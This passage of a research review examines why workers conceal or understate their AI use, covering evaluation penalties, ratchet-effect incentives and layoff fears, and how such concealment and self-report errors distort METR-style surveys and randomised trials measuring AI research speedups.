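| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Visibility cut reliance on the AI by about a seventh and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but the small difference in accuracy before they saw the AI's answer was well within chance. They didn't become better at spotting the AI's mistakes either. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches made by workers with hidden reliance, their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4. Workers with visible reliance gained 20.3 points, about what they would have gained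 by rejecting good and bad advice at random.

A simple model explains the loss. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the AI's chance of being right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever

*p* ≤ κ.

If the evaluator also dislikes reliance, the worker should switch only when

*p* ≤ κ − λ,

where λ is the penalty for one more unit of reliance, measured in units of accuracy. Workers whose confidence lies between the two thresholds keep their own answer although the AI's is more likely to be right. The model also covers workplaces that reward AI use. There λ is negative, so people accept AI answers that are worse than their own, and accuracy falls again.

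To estimate λ, Almog asked 93 rehired workers to score 20 profiles of other rehired workers. The evaluators earned more if the person they were eventually paired with did well. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each additional percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three extra uses of the AI's advice lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. If workers expected the HR specialist to judge them the same way, λ would be 0.36 and the threshold would fall from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who was 60% sure of an answer would then reject advice that was right 85% of the time. The evaluators penalized reliance even though they had recently worked under scrutiny themselves.

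Almog also examined what the workers feared AI use would signal. At the end of the first job, each chose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile would cover their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would not mention AI, 11.9% chose confidence. This rose to 25.8% among workers who believed the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average. The instructions had reminded this second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which may explain some of the difference. But about 30% of the group asked Almog to leave out the information about AI, which suggests that the worry was real.

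Almog's freelancers could not hide their reliance on AI, so they gave up some of its help. A worker who can hide AI use gets the full benefit without the penalty, so even a conscientious worker has a reason to do so. This also matters for measuring uplift, because workers can change how much they use AI when the people who judge them can see it. The task was narrow, though, since the AI gave yes-or-no advice on images and was not a chatbot or a coding agent.

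### Telling only when asked

Few workers make a single deliberate decision to deceive. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 more freelancers and 145 clients. The most common practice, reported by 16 of the interviewees, was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. Nine disclosed it with reassurances, for example that AI had only helped with brainstorming. Eight decided case by case, five always volunteered it and three never disclosed it.

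The freelancers interviewed usually had no written AI policy from the client, so they looked for hints in the job itself. One interpreted an order for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday as "a clear green light for AI". Most also assumed that clients could recognise AI work, so they took a lack of objection as acceptance. Those who worried about the occasional hostile client decided that the extra jobs they could finish with AI were worth the risk.

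Clients' average confidence that they could detect AI was only 3.11 out of 5, so many were not giving the silent consent that freelancers imagined. About a quarter of clients (25.9%) expected freelancers to volunteer their AI use, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Yet 78% of clients would have permitted AI, while 66% of freelancers believed they had permission, though this gap could be due to chance. Some freelancers were probably not disclosing AI use that their client would have accepted.

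According to Hwang and colleagues, most of the freelancers who kept quiet did so because AI was so common that mentioning it seemed unnecessary or even awkward, like telling a boss which email program you use. They were not afraid of the client's reaction. People may prefer this explanation to admitting fear, but it is consistent with their behavior, since most would have answered a direct question. Zhang and colleagues would call this passive non-disclosure rather than active concealment.

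Clients' policies also discouraged disclosure where clients most wanted it. In a further survey of 100 freelancers, respondents were more willing to disclose AI use the more a policy encouraged it. Under an outright ban, clients wanted to know about violations, but freelancers often reasoned that disclosure would only prove their misconduct. Under permissive policies, around half of freelancers thought they should volunteer the information, while most clients said they did not need it.

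Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, found fear of judgment even among heavy AI users. People's willingness to disclose AI use depended on their communities' norms and on whether they expected to lose credit, and had little to do with how proud they were of the work. Only 52 people completed the survey, many of them from the researchers' own networks. One lecturer, by contrast, would not tell colleagues who were enthusiastic about AI about a failed AI experiment.

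### When the penalty shrinks

Evaluators who use AI themselves are usually more forgiving. In the study of Python code, reviewers who had never used the company's assistant took 0.90 points off an engineer for using AI, while those who had used it imposed no measurable penalty. The harshest judgments came from men who hadn't used it, who took 1.79 points off women. Schilke and Reimann found that familiarity had a weaker effect. People with favourable attitudes to technology penalised AI users less but still penalised them, and so did frequent AI users. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors, and younger participants reacted more strongly against doctors who said they used AI. Youth is only a rough proxy for familiarity, but this result is a reason to doubt that the penalty will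 disappear as a new generation starts work.

How people judge AI users also depends on the task. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. They rated AI users as a worse fit for the manual job but a slightly better fit for the digital one. This supports the inference explanation, since an evaluator who thinks AI will improve the work has a reason to want someone who uses it. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters were also more likely to invite applicants who listed AI skills, although those hiring graphic designers were divided. Evaluators can value a person's ability to use AI and still think less of them for using it on a particular piece of work.

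Clinicians can think less of a colleague for using AI even when they believe it is useful. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* found that 276 clinicians rated a doctor's skill at 5.93 out of 7 without AI and 3.79 when the doctor relied on it as the main tool for decisions, although they accepted that AI could improve accuracy. The rating was 4.99 when the doctor was described as using AI only to verify a decision, so this framing removed a little over half of the penalty.

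Disclosure may increase trust among readers who already suspect AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes Akpinar and colleagues' experiment with research abstracts. Without a statement about AI, readers speculated about who or what had written the text. A statement ended the speculation and increased trust, though abstracts written entirely by AI still scored lowest. Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that disclosure reduced trust whether or not people already knew about the AI use.

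Few economists disclose AI use. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found 1,167 disclosures in 16,300 working papers, or about 7%. Solo authors disclosed it more often than larger teams did, even though they might seem to have the most to lose, because readers know exactly who used the tool. This is weak evidence against a reputational motive for hiding AI use, because most of the disclosures came from a handful of sources.

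### Colleagues with a track record

Almost all of these evaluators were judging strangers. Reif told Dolan that the researchers cannot say what happens when an employee with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI, and that the penalty may be weaker among people who know each other.

The inference explanation predicts a much smaller penalty for admitting AI use when the analyst already has a good reputation. In the earlier example, suppose the manager is already 90% sure that the analyst is skilled. A good report without AI raises this to 96%, and a good report with AI raises it to 91%. The analyst gives up about 5 points of credit by mentioning AI, compared with 22 for a stranger. A new employee would therefore have more reason to stay silent than an established one. But the established employee could lose this protection if the manager later discovers that AI also produced much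 of the work behind their reputation.

The closest thing to a test gave a discouraging result. Almog told half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible that the HR specialist had been assured of their strong record on Upwork. They cut their reliance just as much as the others, and some said the assurance had raised expectations they now had to meet. But this test measured the workers' fears rather than the specialist's judgments, and one sentence of reassurance is a poor substitute for years of working together. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that coworkers came to see AI users as dependent on AI and helped them less, so being a colleague does not by itself prevent the penalty.

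### Workplaces where nearly everyone uses AI

If everyone uses AI, observers learn nothing new from an admission, so both explanations predict that the penalty should fade. Ober's account of Schilke and Reimann's work allows that it may. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran the best test, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. In late 2025 they asked 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, to review four pieces of code each. A note with each piece gave the author's rank and whether the author had used AI.

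Mentioning AI had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed (*d* = −0.07), but reviewers thought less of the same code, and of its author, when the author was junior. The lack of a detectable AI effect fits the earlier finding that engineers who used AI did not penalise others for using it. In the company where Acar and colleagues found a penalty, only 41% of engineers had tried the AI assistant after a year.

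An important weakness of the Microsoft result is that the researchers did not check how many reviewers noticed the mention of AI, which was part of an ordinary description of the code. At least some did, since reviewers brought up AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code labelled as AI-assisted, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. The uncertainty around the estimate extends down to roughly −0.27 on the *d* scale. If a fifth of reviewers missed the mention, a penalty of 0.31 among the others would average about 0.25 across all reviewers, which the data could not rule out.

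Atlassian's experiment is harder to reconcile with a penalty that fades as use spreads. In its survey that spring, 94% of US knowledge workers had used AI in the previous month, yet disclosing AI use still did considerable damage to a worker's reputation. Participants whose teams celebrated AI use rated AI users as only slightly lazier than colleagues who had not mentioned AI, and as more efficient. Participants described their own teams, so the celebration may not have caused the difference, but widespread use does not seem to be enough to remove the penalty if people still regard using AI as slightly shameful.

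AI labs are probably closer to Microsoft than to Atlassian's average office, so a researcher there is unlikely to lose much by saying that AI helped. But the Microsoft notes disclosed only that the author had used AI, not that it had done nearly all the work or that a week's task had taken two days. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) suggests that the extent of the help can matter even where some help is normal. The study had AI models review 150 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changing only the statement about AI use. Statements admitting to help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings, but there was some evidence of lower ratings when the statement credited an AI agent or named an AI as the author. Human managers may judge differently, but a researcher whose agent ran an entire experiment could still damage their reputation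 by saying so, even in a lab where everybody uses AI.

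## The fear of higher targets, lower pay and lost jobs

A researcher can lose something by reporting that a five-day experiment now takes two days, even if colleagues think no less of AI users. A manager may start to expect two experiments a week. When workers hold back output or hide better methods because they expect good results to raise their future targets, economists call it the *ratchet effect*. Unlike the evaluation penalty, it does not depend on anybody disapproving of AI, because a manager who admires the new method has just as much reason to raise the target.

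### How the ratchet works

Much of the early theory concerned planned economies, where officials set production targets for factories. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, pointed out that a factory usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce. Planners therefore used current output as a guide to future targets, a practice that Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called almost universal. Weitzman modelled how a factory weighs a bigger reward now against harder targets later.

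The same thing can happen in an office. A worker finds a faster method and produces more. The employer now has a better idea of how much the worker can do, and raises the target or cuts the rate of pay. A worker who expects this slows down or hides the method, and the employer never finds out how much the worker could have produced.

A small example shows how much of a reward the ratchet can take away. Suppose a worker earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target, and that every year the employer moves the target part of the way towards the latest output:

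next target = target + λ × (output − target).

If λ is 0.5, one extra unit this year raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. For a worker who expects to stay indefinitely and discounts future income at a rate *r* per year, the extra unit is really worth

*b* × *r* / (*r* + λ).

With a bonus of $1 and a discount rate of 10%, that comes to about 17 cents. A worker who plans to leave at the end of the year would keep the whole dollar, and so would have no reason to hold back.

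An employer could avoid the problem by promising never to raise the target, but workers may not believe the promise. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied contracts in which the employer cannot commit to future terms, which they noted are very common inside organisations because contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee everything. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) lists several ways an employer can get around a promise while keeping to the letter of it, such as giving the job to new workers at a lower rate or reclassifying it. In models of this problem, capable workers typically copy less capable ones so that the employer cannot tell them apart.

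### When hiding pays

For someone who has already automated part of a job, hiding pays when

*h* × *v* × *n* > *R*,

where *h* is the number of hours saved each week that the employer would otherwise fill with new work, *v* is what an hour of that time is worth to the worker, *n* is the number of weeks the worker expects the arrangement to last, and *R* is everything the worker expects to gain by telling.

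If a script saves a worker 20 hours a week, the worker values each hour at $25, and the arrangement is expected to last 50 weeks, the saved time is worth $25,000. A one-time bonus of $5,000 would be far too small to persuade the worker to reveal the script. A raise would have to add $500 a week, half of a full-time wage at $25 an hour.

Less generous assumptions lower the figure but do not reverse the result. If there is a 2% chance each week that the manager finds out, the arrangement lasts an average of about 32 of the 50 weeks, and the time is worth about $15,900. Hours spent pretending to work may also be worth less than hours at home; at $10 each, the original 1,000 hours are worth $10,000. A fairly small payment can be enough when workers have less to lose, as in an experiment in Pakistani soccer-ball factories. For researchers who would happily spend the saved time on more experiments,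 *v* is close to zero and the ratchet gives them little reason to hide anything.

The threat of dismissal also discourages workers from disclosing their automation. If disclosure carries a 10% chance of losing the job, and the worker would then go half a year without pay, the expected loss is about $2,600. The time saved is worth much more than that, so a worker can have a strong reason to stay silent without being very afraid of losing the job.

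The employer could afford a much larger bonus. Twenty hours a week of this worker's labour costs $25,000 over the 50 weeks, and if ten people do the same job, the method could save ten times as much. But the employer can't judge the method without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it.

### Piecework and the machine shop

Long before AI, factory workers had the same problem with piecework, where pay depends on the number of items finished. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (1942) attributed much of workers' distrust of such schemes to their experience of employers cutting rates and speeding up the work. Workers had responded by striking, limiting output and refusing to work alongside "pace-setters".

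*Restriction of output among unorganized workers* (Mathewson, 1931) collected cases of workers limiting their output in workplaces without unions, so union rules cannot explain them. In one case that Cardella and Depew quote, a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking plant found he could easily fit more than his colleagues usually did. They warned him that if the boss noticed, the whole group would have to match him and their pay rates would be cut.

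According to Clawson's 1980 history of the period, which Cardella and Depew also quote, workers learned from experience roughly how far their earnings could rise above the ordinary daily wage before management cut the rate.

In a 1952 article reprinted in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, the sociologist Donald Roy described a machine shop where he had worked. The machinists held back output every day and hid faster methods from the time-study men whose measurements set the rates. Their secrecy about methods is the closest parallel to hidden automation, since a machinist who waited until the time-study man had left to use a faster method could do the job in less time than the rate assumed.

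Roy found that machinists in the shop restricted output in several ways. They stuck to an informal quota, and on badly paid jobs they also loafed because extra effort would have earned them little or nothing. Fear of a rate cut explains the quota better than it explains the loafing, so the ratchet does not account for all the lost output. Being watched can also affect output in itself. Workers in a Chinese factory produced more when a curtain hid them from managers.

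A salaried worker who hides an AI tool is in a better position than the man with the brass plates, who had to give up piecework earnings to stay within the customary number. The salaried worker can deliver the usual report on the usual day, lose no pay, and keep the time the tool saves.

### Laboratory tests

Factory accounts rarely show how much workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew measured this directly by paying students to stuff envelopes for a real university mailing in two ten-minute periods. In the baseline condition, students earned 20 cents per envelope in both periods. In a second condition, the rate fell to 10 cents in the second period for anyone who finished more than 29 in the first. In two group conditions, the rate fell for all seven members if at least four of them passed 29.

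| Condition | Average output, first period | Finished 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of a cut | 34.6 | 24% |
| Cut depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| Cut depends on the group, no discussion | 33.5 | 29% |
| Cut depends on the group, after three minutes' discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

The students' caution made financial sense. Someone who worked at the baseline averages of 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second would earn $11.39 if the rate fell, while stopping at 29 in the first period would earn about $14.74. Those who held back were also slower in the second period, probably because they had practised less. A worker who hides an AI tool but uses it every day still gets that practice.

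In the group conditions, each student could hope that others would limit their output, and without discussion hardly anyone held back. Three minutes of private conversation restored much of the restriction, even though nobody could check afterwards who had kept to an agreement. The clear cut-off probably made coordination easier than in a real office, where people have to guess how much output is too much.

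Other tests have mostly produced similar results. Cooper and colleagues' 1999 study, as summarised by Cardella and Depew, found a ratchet effect among both students and Chinese factory managers. A field experiment at a tree-planting firm found that workers planted less during a trial period when low productivity could get them a higher rate of pay later. Chaudhuri's 1998 experiment found little sign of the effect, but the participants playing employers seldom raised quotas after good results, so those playing workers had little to fear.

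Competition can largely remove the effect. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), capable workers chose between high and low output, knowing that high output could lead the firm to impose worse terms in the next period. Many chose low output. When the researchers introduced competition, either among firms or among workers, the effect nearly disappeared. A likely reason is that workers with a choice of employers can leave one that raises its demands, and workers with many rivals for a job risk losing it if they look mediocre.

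This should weaken the ratchet at AI labs, which compete hard for researchers. But competition protects researchers less for their automation than for their talent. A researcher who is good at designing experiments takes that ability to the next employer, while colleagues can keep using a script or a set of agent instructions after its author leaves. If the saving comes mainly from the tool, a rival lab has little reason to pay extra for the person who found it.

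### Lower pay for AI users

An employer who learns that AI did part of a job might also pay less for it, even if the target stays the same. In *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 3,346 participants across 10 studies to decide how much workers should receive. Participants consistently gave less to workers who used AI tools. This gives workers less reason to disclose that they used AI.

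*The AI Penalty*, the 2026 version of the research, covers 13 studies with 4,956 people, including some studies in which gig workers received real money. It attributes the pay cuts to the beliefs that AI users put in less effort and contributed less of the core idea. Workers who kept creative control of the central part of a task recovered most of the lost pay. This gives people who admit to using AI a reason to understate its share of the work, for instance by saying that it only tidied up an analysis it had designed. Contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the penalty, so a permanent employee whose contract fixes the salary would probably lose less than a gig worker.

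Some people will pay to reduce an AI user's earnings. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, analysed decisions by 491 people in Britain who judged workers with a £1 bonus for correctly counting emojis in five pictures. Each judge had 40p and could spend it to destroy part of the bonus. Every penny spent destroyed 5p, and the judge gained nothing from it. On average, judges destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI for all five pictures. Some people destroy money in such games whatever the other person did, so AI use does not account for the whole 36%, but the amount destroyed rose steadily with the number of pictures on which a worker had used AI.

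Denying AI use did not fully protect these workers either. Judges destroyed more of the bonus when a worker only reported not using AI than when the record confirmed it, presumably because they doubted the report. But at high levels of use, they were harsher when the record revealed it than when the worker reported it.

Workers' expectations about pay are mixed. In *AI in the Workplace* (2026), a small interview study, one IT worker thought pay would stay the same because using AI would become normal. Another expected companies to recover the cost of AI from the staff budget. Two wondered whether a lower salary would be reasonable if they worked fewer hours. Workers who hide the hours AI saves them avoid a similar trade-off. AI use may also hurt promotion prospects. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI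 had done all his good work, and who believes this stalled his promotion.

### Layoffs and concealment

The survey most often used to connect concealment with layoffs is weak evidence. ResumeBuilder's *3 in 5 workers are secretly using AI* (2026) surveyed only people already worried about layoffs at their company. Of the 1,000 respondents, 607 had used AI to take over a coworker's tasks, and the 62.8% concealment figure applies only to them. Some of them had told their manager that they used AI, but not how much of the work it did.

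ResumeBuilder's survey found that 74.3% of workers at companies with many layoffs in the past year had taken over a coworker's tasks. Caldwell misreports this figure as the level to which concealment rose at companies that had already made layoffs. ResumeBuilder's release gives no rate of concealment for those companies, so the survey does not show that layoffs make people hide more.

The ResumeBuilder survey does show that frightened workers see a risk in being open about their use of AI. Among those who had taken over tasks, 61.6% said they would worry about their job if their manager fully understood how much AI was doing. But these workers visibly did more work and hid how they did it, whereas the ratchet effect predicts that they would hold back output. Half had told people they were "taking initiative to grow into the role", and 28.2% that they were just working harder. About a fifth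 were promoted. Another 44.2% got more responsibility. ResumeBuilder counts this as a career reward, but it could equally be an example of the ratchet effect.

The two fears therefore affect measurements of uplift differently. Workers who fear higher targets keep their output flat, while those who fear a layoff may raise it and let their manager credit them for the gain. Some employees have even admitted tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective, Angelo (2026) reports in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*.

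Most workers do not seem to hide their AI use mainly to save their jobs. In a survey of 500 people by the software company Slingshot, the youngest workers mostly feared being judged (47%) or seen as cutting corners (44%), while older workers mostly felt no need to mention using AI. BetaNews' article on the survey, *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, does not list job loss among the reasons. An AI governance auditor whom Caldwell interviewed also thought people were mainly protecting their reputation for competence.

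*The AI Workplace Audit* (Kurtuy, 2026) reports a survey of 858 US workers who use AI, run for the résumé company Novorésumé. Only 9.3% were anxious that AI would replace them, and 57.9% thought their job was completely safe from it. Yet 47% had used AI to finish work early and spent the remaining paid hours on personal activities, rising to 66.6% among those who used AI several times a day. Just over half had a manager who either had no idea how much they used AI or knew only that they used it. Workers who keep the saved time have something to lose if their manager finds out, even if they don't fear losing their job. The survey does not report how often they did this or how many hours they kept, so a worker who finished early once counts the same as one who does it every day.

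Fear of job loss may be growing. O'Brien and Sanders's *‘I don’t need help’* (2026) cites Gallup polling that found more frequent AI use at work alongside more alarm about new technology replacing jobs. But in separate Gallup findings, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason, though it may have contributed to other layoffs through restructuring. Resume Genius asked laid-off workers whether AI had played any role, and CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports that 22% said their employer had confirmed it and another 31% suspected it. A worker who suspects that AI leads to layoffs acts on that suspicion when deciding whether to tell a manager about an automated task, whether or not it is right.

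Gallup also found that people who used AI at least monthly appeared safer from layoffs than those who did not. This gives workers a reason to tell their boss they use AI, but not to reveal that it has halved the time a job takes, since they can appear up to date and still keep the saved time for themselves.

### Why a team might keep the saving

A team leader has a similar choice about the whole team. Suppose ten people can now do their old work in 70% of the time. If the leader reports this, the company could ask for about 40% more output, or for the same output from seven people. Keeping quiet protects three jobs, their budget and some slack for bad weeks. Cardella and Depew describe the same incentive in companies with several divisions, where a productive division may work less efficiently to avoid getting fewer resources or a higher target.

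The envelope experiment suggests that teams could keep the secret if members talk to each other, though any one of them could reveal it. A leader who controls what goes into the team's reports has an easier task than the experiment's seven strangers, who had three minutes to agree.

There is little evidence that teams hide AI savings for these reasons. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) examined whether the ratchet weakens the incentives of senior managers and executives, which is closer to the question than studies of envelope stuffers. They also used a model to show that earlier tests could detect a ratchet effect where none existed, so some of the older evidence from real companies may be weaker than it appears.

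In one case Caldwell reports, a team lead used AI to prepare data before passing it on and never told the manager, who saw output rise and praised the whole group. When asked why, the team lead said the final output belonged to the team, not the tool. By the team lead's account, the motive was credit, and headcount did not come up.

While an AI lab is hiring, its teams may have less reason to protect their headcount by hiding automation, and competition for compute could push them to disclose it. A team that says its agents can run five times as many experiments has a good argument for more machines.

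## Measuring research speedups by asking researchers and running trials

A lab can estimate how much AI speeds up its research by asking its researchers, or by running a trial in which people do some of their work with AI and some without it. Hidden automation distorts the results of both methods. Even researchers who hide nothing can give badly wrong answers, because the speedup is harder to judge than it seems.

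### The week that never happened

Someone who says AI makes them twice as fast is comparing their actual week with an imagined week without AI, which gets harder to picture as their memory of working without it fades. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey of technical workers had been programming with AI for 19 months on average.

It is also unclear whether respondents should imagine the tasks they would have done without AI or the tasks they actually did. These differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to spend an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes a day.

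The old day's work would take six hours with AI, so on the old tasks the engineer is 8/6 ≈ 1.33 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so on the new tasks the engineer is 12/8 = 1.5 times as fast. The growth in the value of the work lies somewhere between:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

If the value of a day's work is, say, the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, a factor of 1.41. The three figures move further apart as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the engineer is 1.67 times as fast on the old tasks and 3 times as fast on the new ones, while value grows by a factor of 2.24. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. METR warns that in practice the inequalities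 could sometimes reverse.

The time saved on new tasks can exceed the added value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill call extreme cases of this "Cadillac tasks". They describe how one of them started building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working app from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months, but he had built almost none, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

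METR gives a similar example of an academic who uses AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the week and AI speeds up nothing else, the academic's overall speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. The academic could honestly report being almost four times as fast, even though AI helped only with the website.

### The 2025 trial

A randomised trial uses real work instead of imagined work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first such trial, which ran between February and June 2025. The 16 experienced developers who took part had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated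 coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers chose their tasks before the flip, so being allowed to use AI could not inflate the measured speedup by leading them to pick tasks that suited it.

Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. That would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were about 0.84 times as fast with AI. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine-learning specialists 38%.

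The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models far weaker than today's, and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were also large, old and very familiar to them, which left less for AI to add. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of AI's effect and the measured effect still matters, because they had just done similar work with and without AI and had no obvious reason to lie.

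The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but others noticed no difference. Rush said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap.

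### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

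METR describes the first of these results as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The original group's estimate changed from a slowdown of about a fifth to a speedup of about a fifth in the follow-up, but the literature review *Vibe Coding* (2026) says it was essentially unchanged.

METR doesn't trust the new figures much either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Others joined but kept certain tasks out of the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had done this. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the reluctance.

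Keeping tasks out of a trial can badly distort its result. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI would cut to two hours. All the work takes 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Agents also made task times harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it hard to say how long either task had taken. METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how large.

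*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by an outside commentator, tried to account for the missing developers and tasks. It gave them half the weight in the estimate and assumed large effects for them, partly by using the largest effect seen for any developer. Even with these deliberately generous assumptions, the estimated speedup was only about 20%. This result is a useful check on claims that selection hid an enormous effect, but it extrapolates from the people who took part to those who stayed away. If the missing tasks were mostly like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two, the adjustment is too small.

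METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

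Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't hold back awkward ones. But the 1.8-fold speedup compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. If we assume, for illustration, that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would have made them about 2.7 times as fast on this task. A fixed task also leaves out the choice of what to work on, which can make the gain in value differ from the gain in speed.

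### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and doctoral students (the largest group), 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 people who had founded or managed a company or team. To separate value from speed, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would still have produced without AI.

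The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. One would expect this gap if people used AI for many quick tasks that were not very important. METR had expected a larger gap.

Answers to two of the value questions differed noticeably, although they should have been roughly the same. Someone who would need two months to match last month's work would have produced about half as much in one month. METR removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents for poor-quality answers, so most were at least moderately consistent, though that doesn't mean their answers were accurate.

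METR also asked people to look back to March 2025, and their median estimate was that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 at that time. This is close to what the developers in the first trial believed around then, and far from what METR measured for those developers. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so they could still be right. But if people in 2026 overestimated their speedup by the same factor as those developers (1.25 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.5), a reported doubling would be an actual increase of about a third. Nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same. According to METR, the first trial is the only study to compare survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

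METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR tentatively suggests that these staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates to more realistic levels. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

METR doubted most of the largest claims. It looked closely at the seven respondents who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It inspected public work from two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain. Two others described their agents as doing things that did not fit METR's own sense of what agents can do. Another respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the agents had increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

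Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. People who answer a long survey about AI may be unusually interested in it. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, which may have attracted some less enthusiastic people. Even so, the medians are a poor guide to what a typical technical worker would say. They are a worse guide to conditions inside an AI lab, because academics and students made up more than a third of the sample.

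### Secret AI use in a trial

In a trial, hidden automation does most damage in the group that is supposed to work without AI. Suppose AI cuts a task from 10 hours to 6, a saving of 40%, and a quarter of the no-AI group secretly uses it. That group's average falls to

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 hours.

The AI group still averages 6 hours, so the measured saving is 3 hours out of 9, or 33%.

The same calculation works for speedup factors. If *F* is the true factor and *s* is the share of the no-AI group that secretly uses AI,

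measured speedup = (1 − *s*) × *F* + *s*.

In the example, a true speedup of 1.67 appears as 1.5. Secret use distorts the measurement more when AI helps more. If AI cut the task from 10 hours to one, the same amount of cheating would make a true speedup of 10 appear as 7.75.

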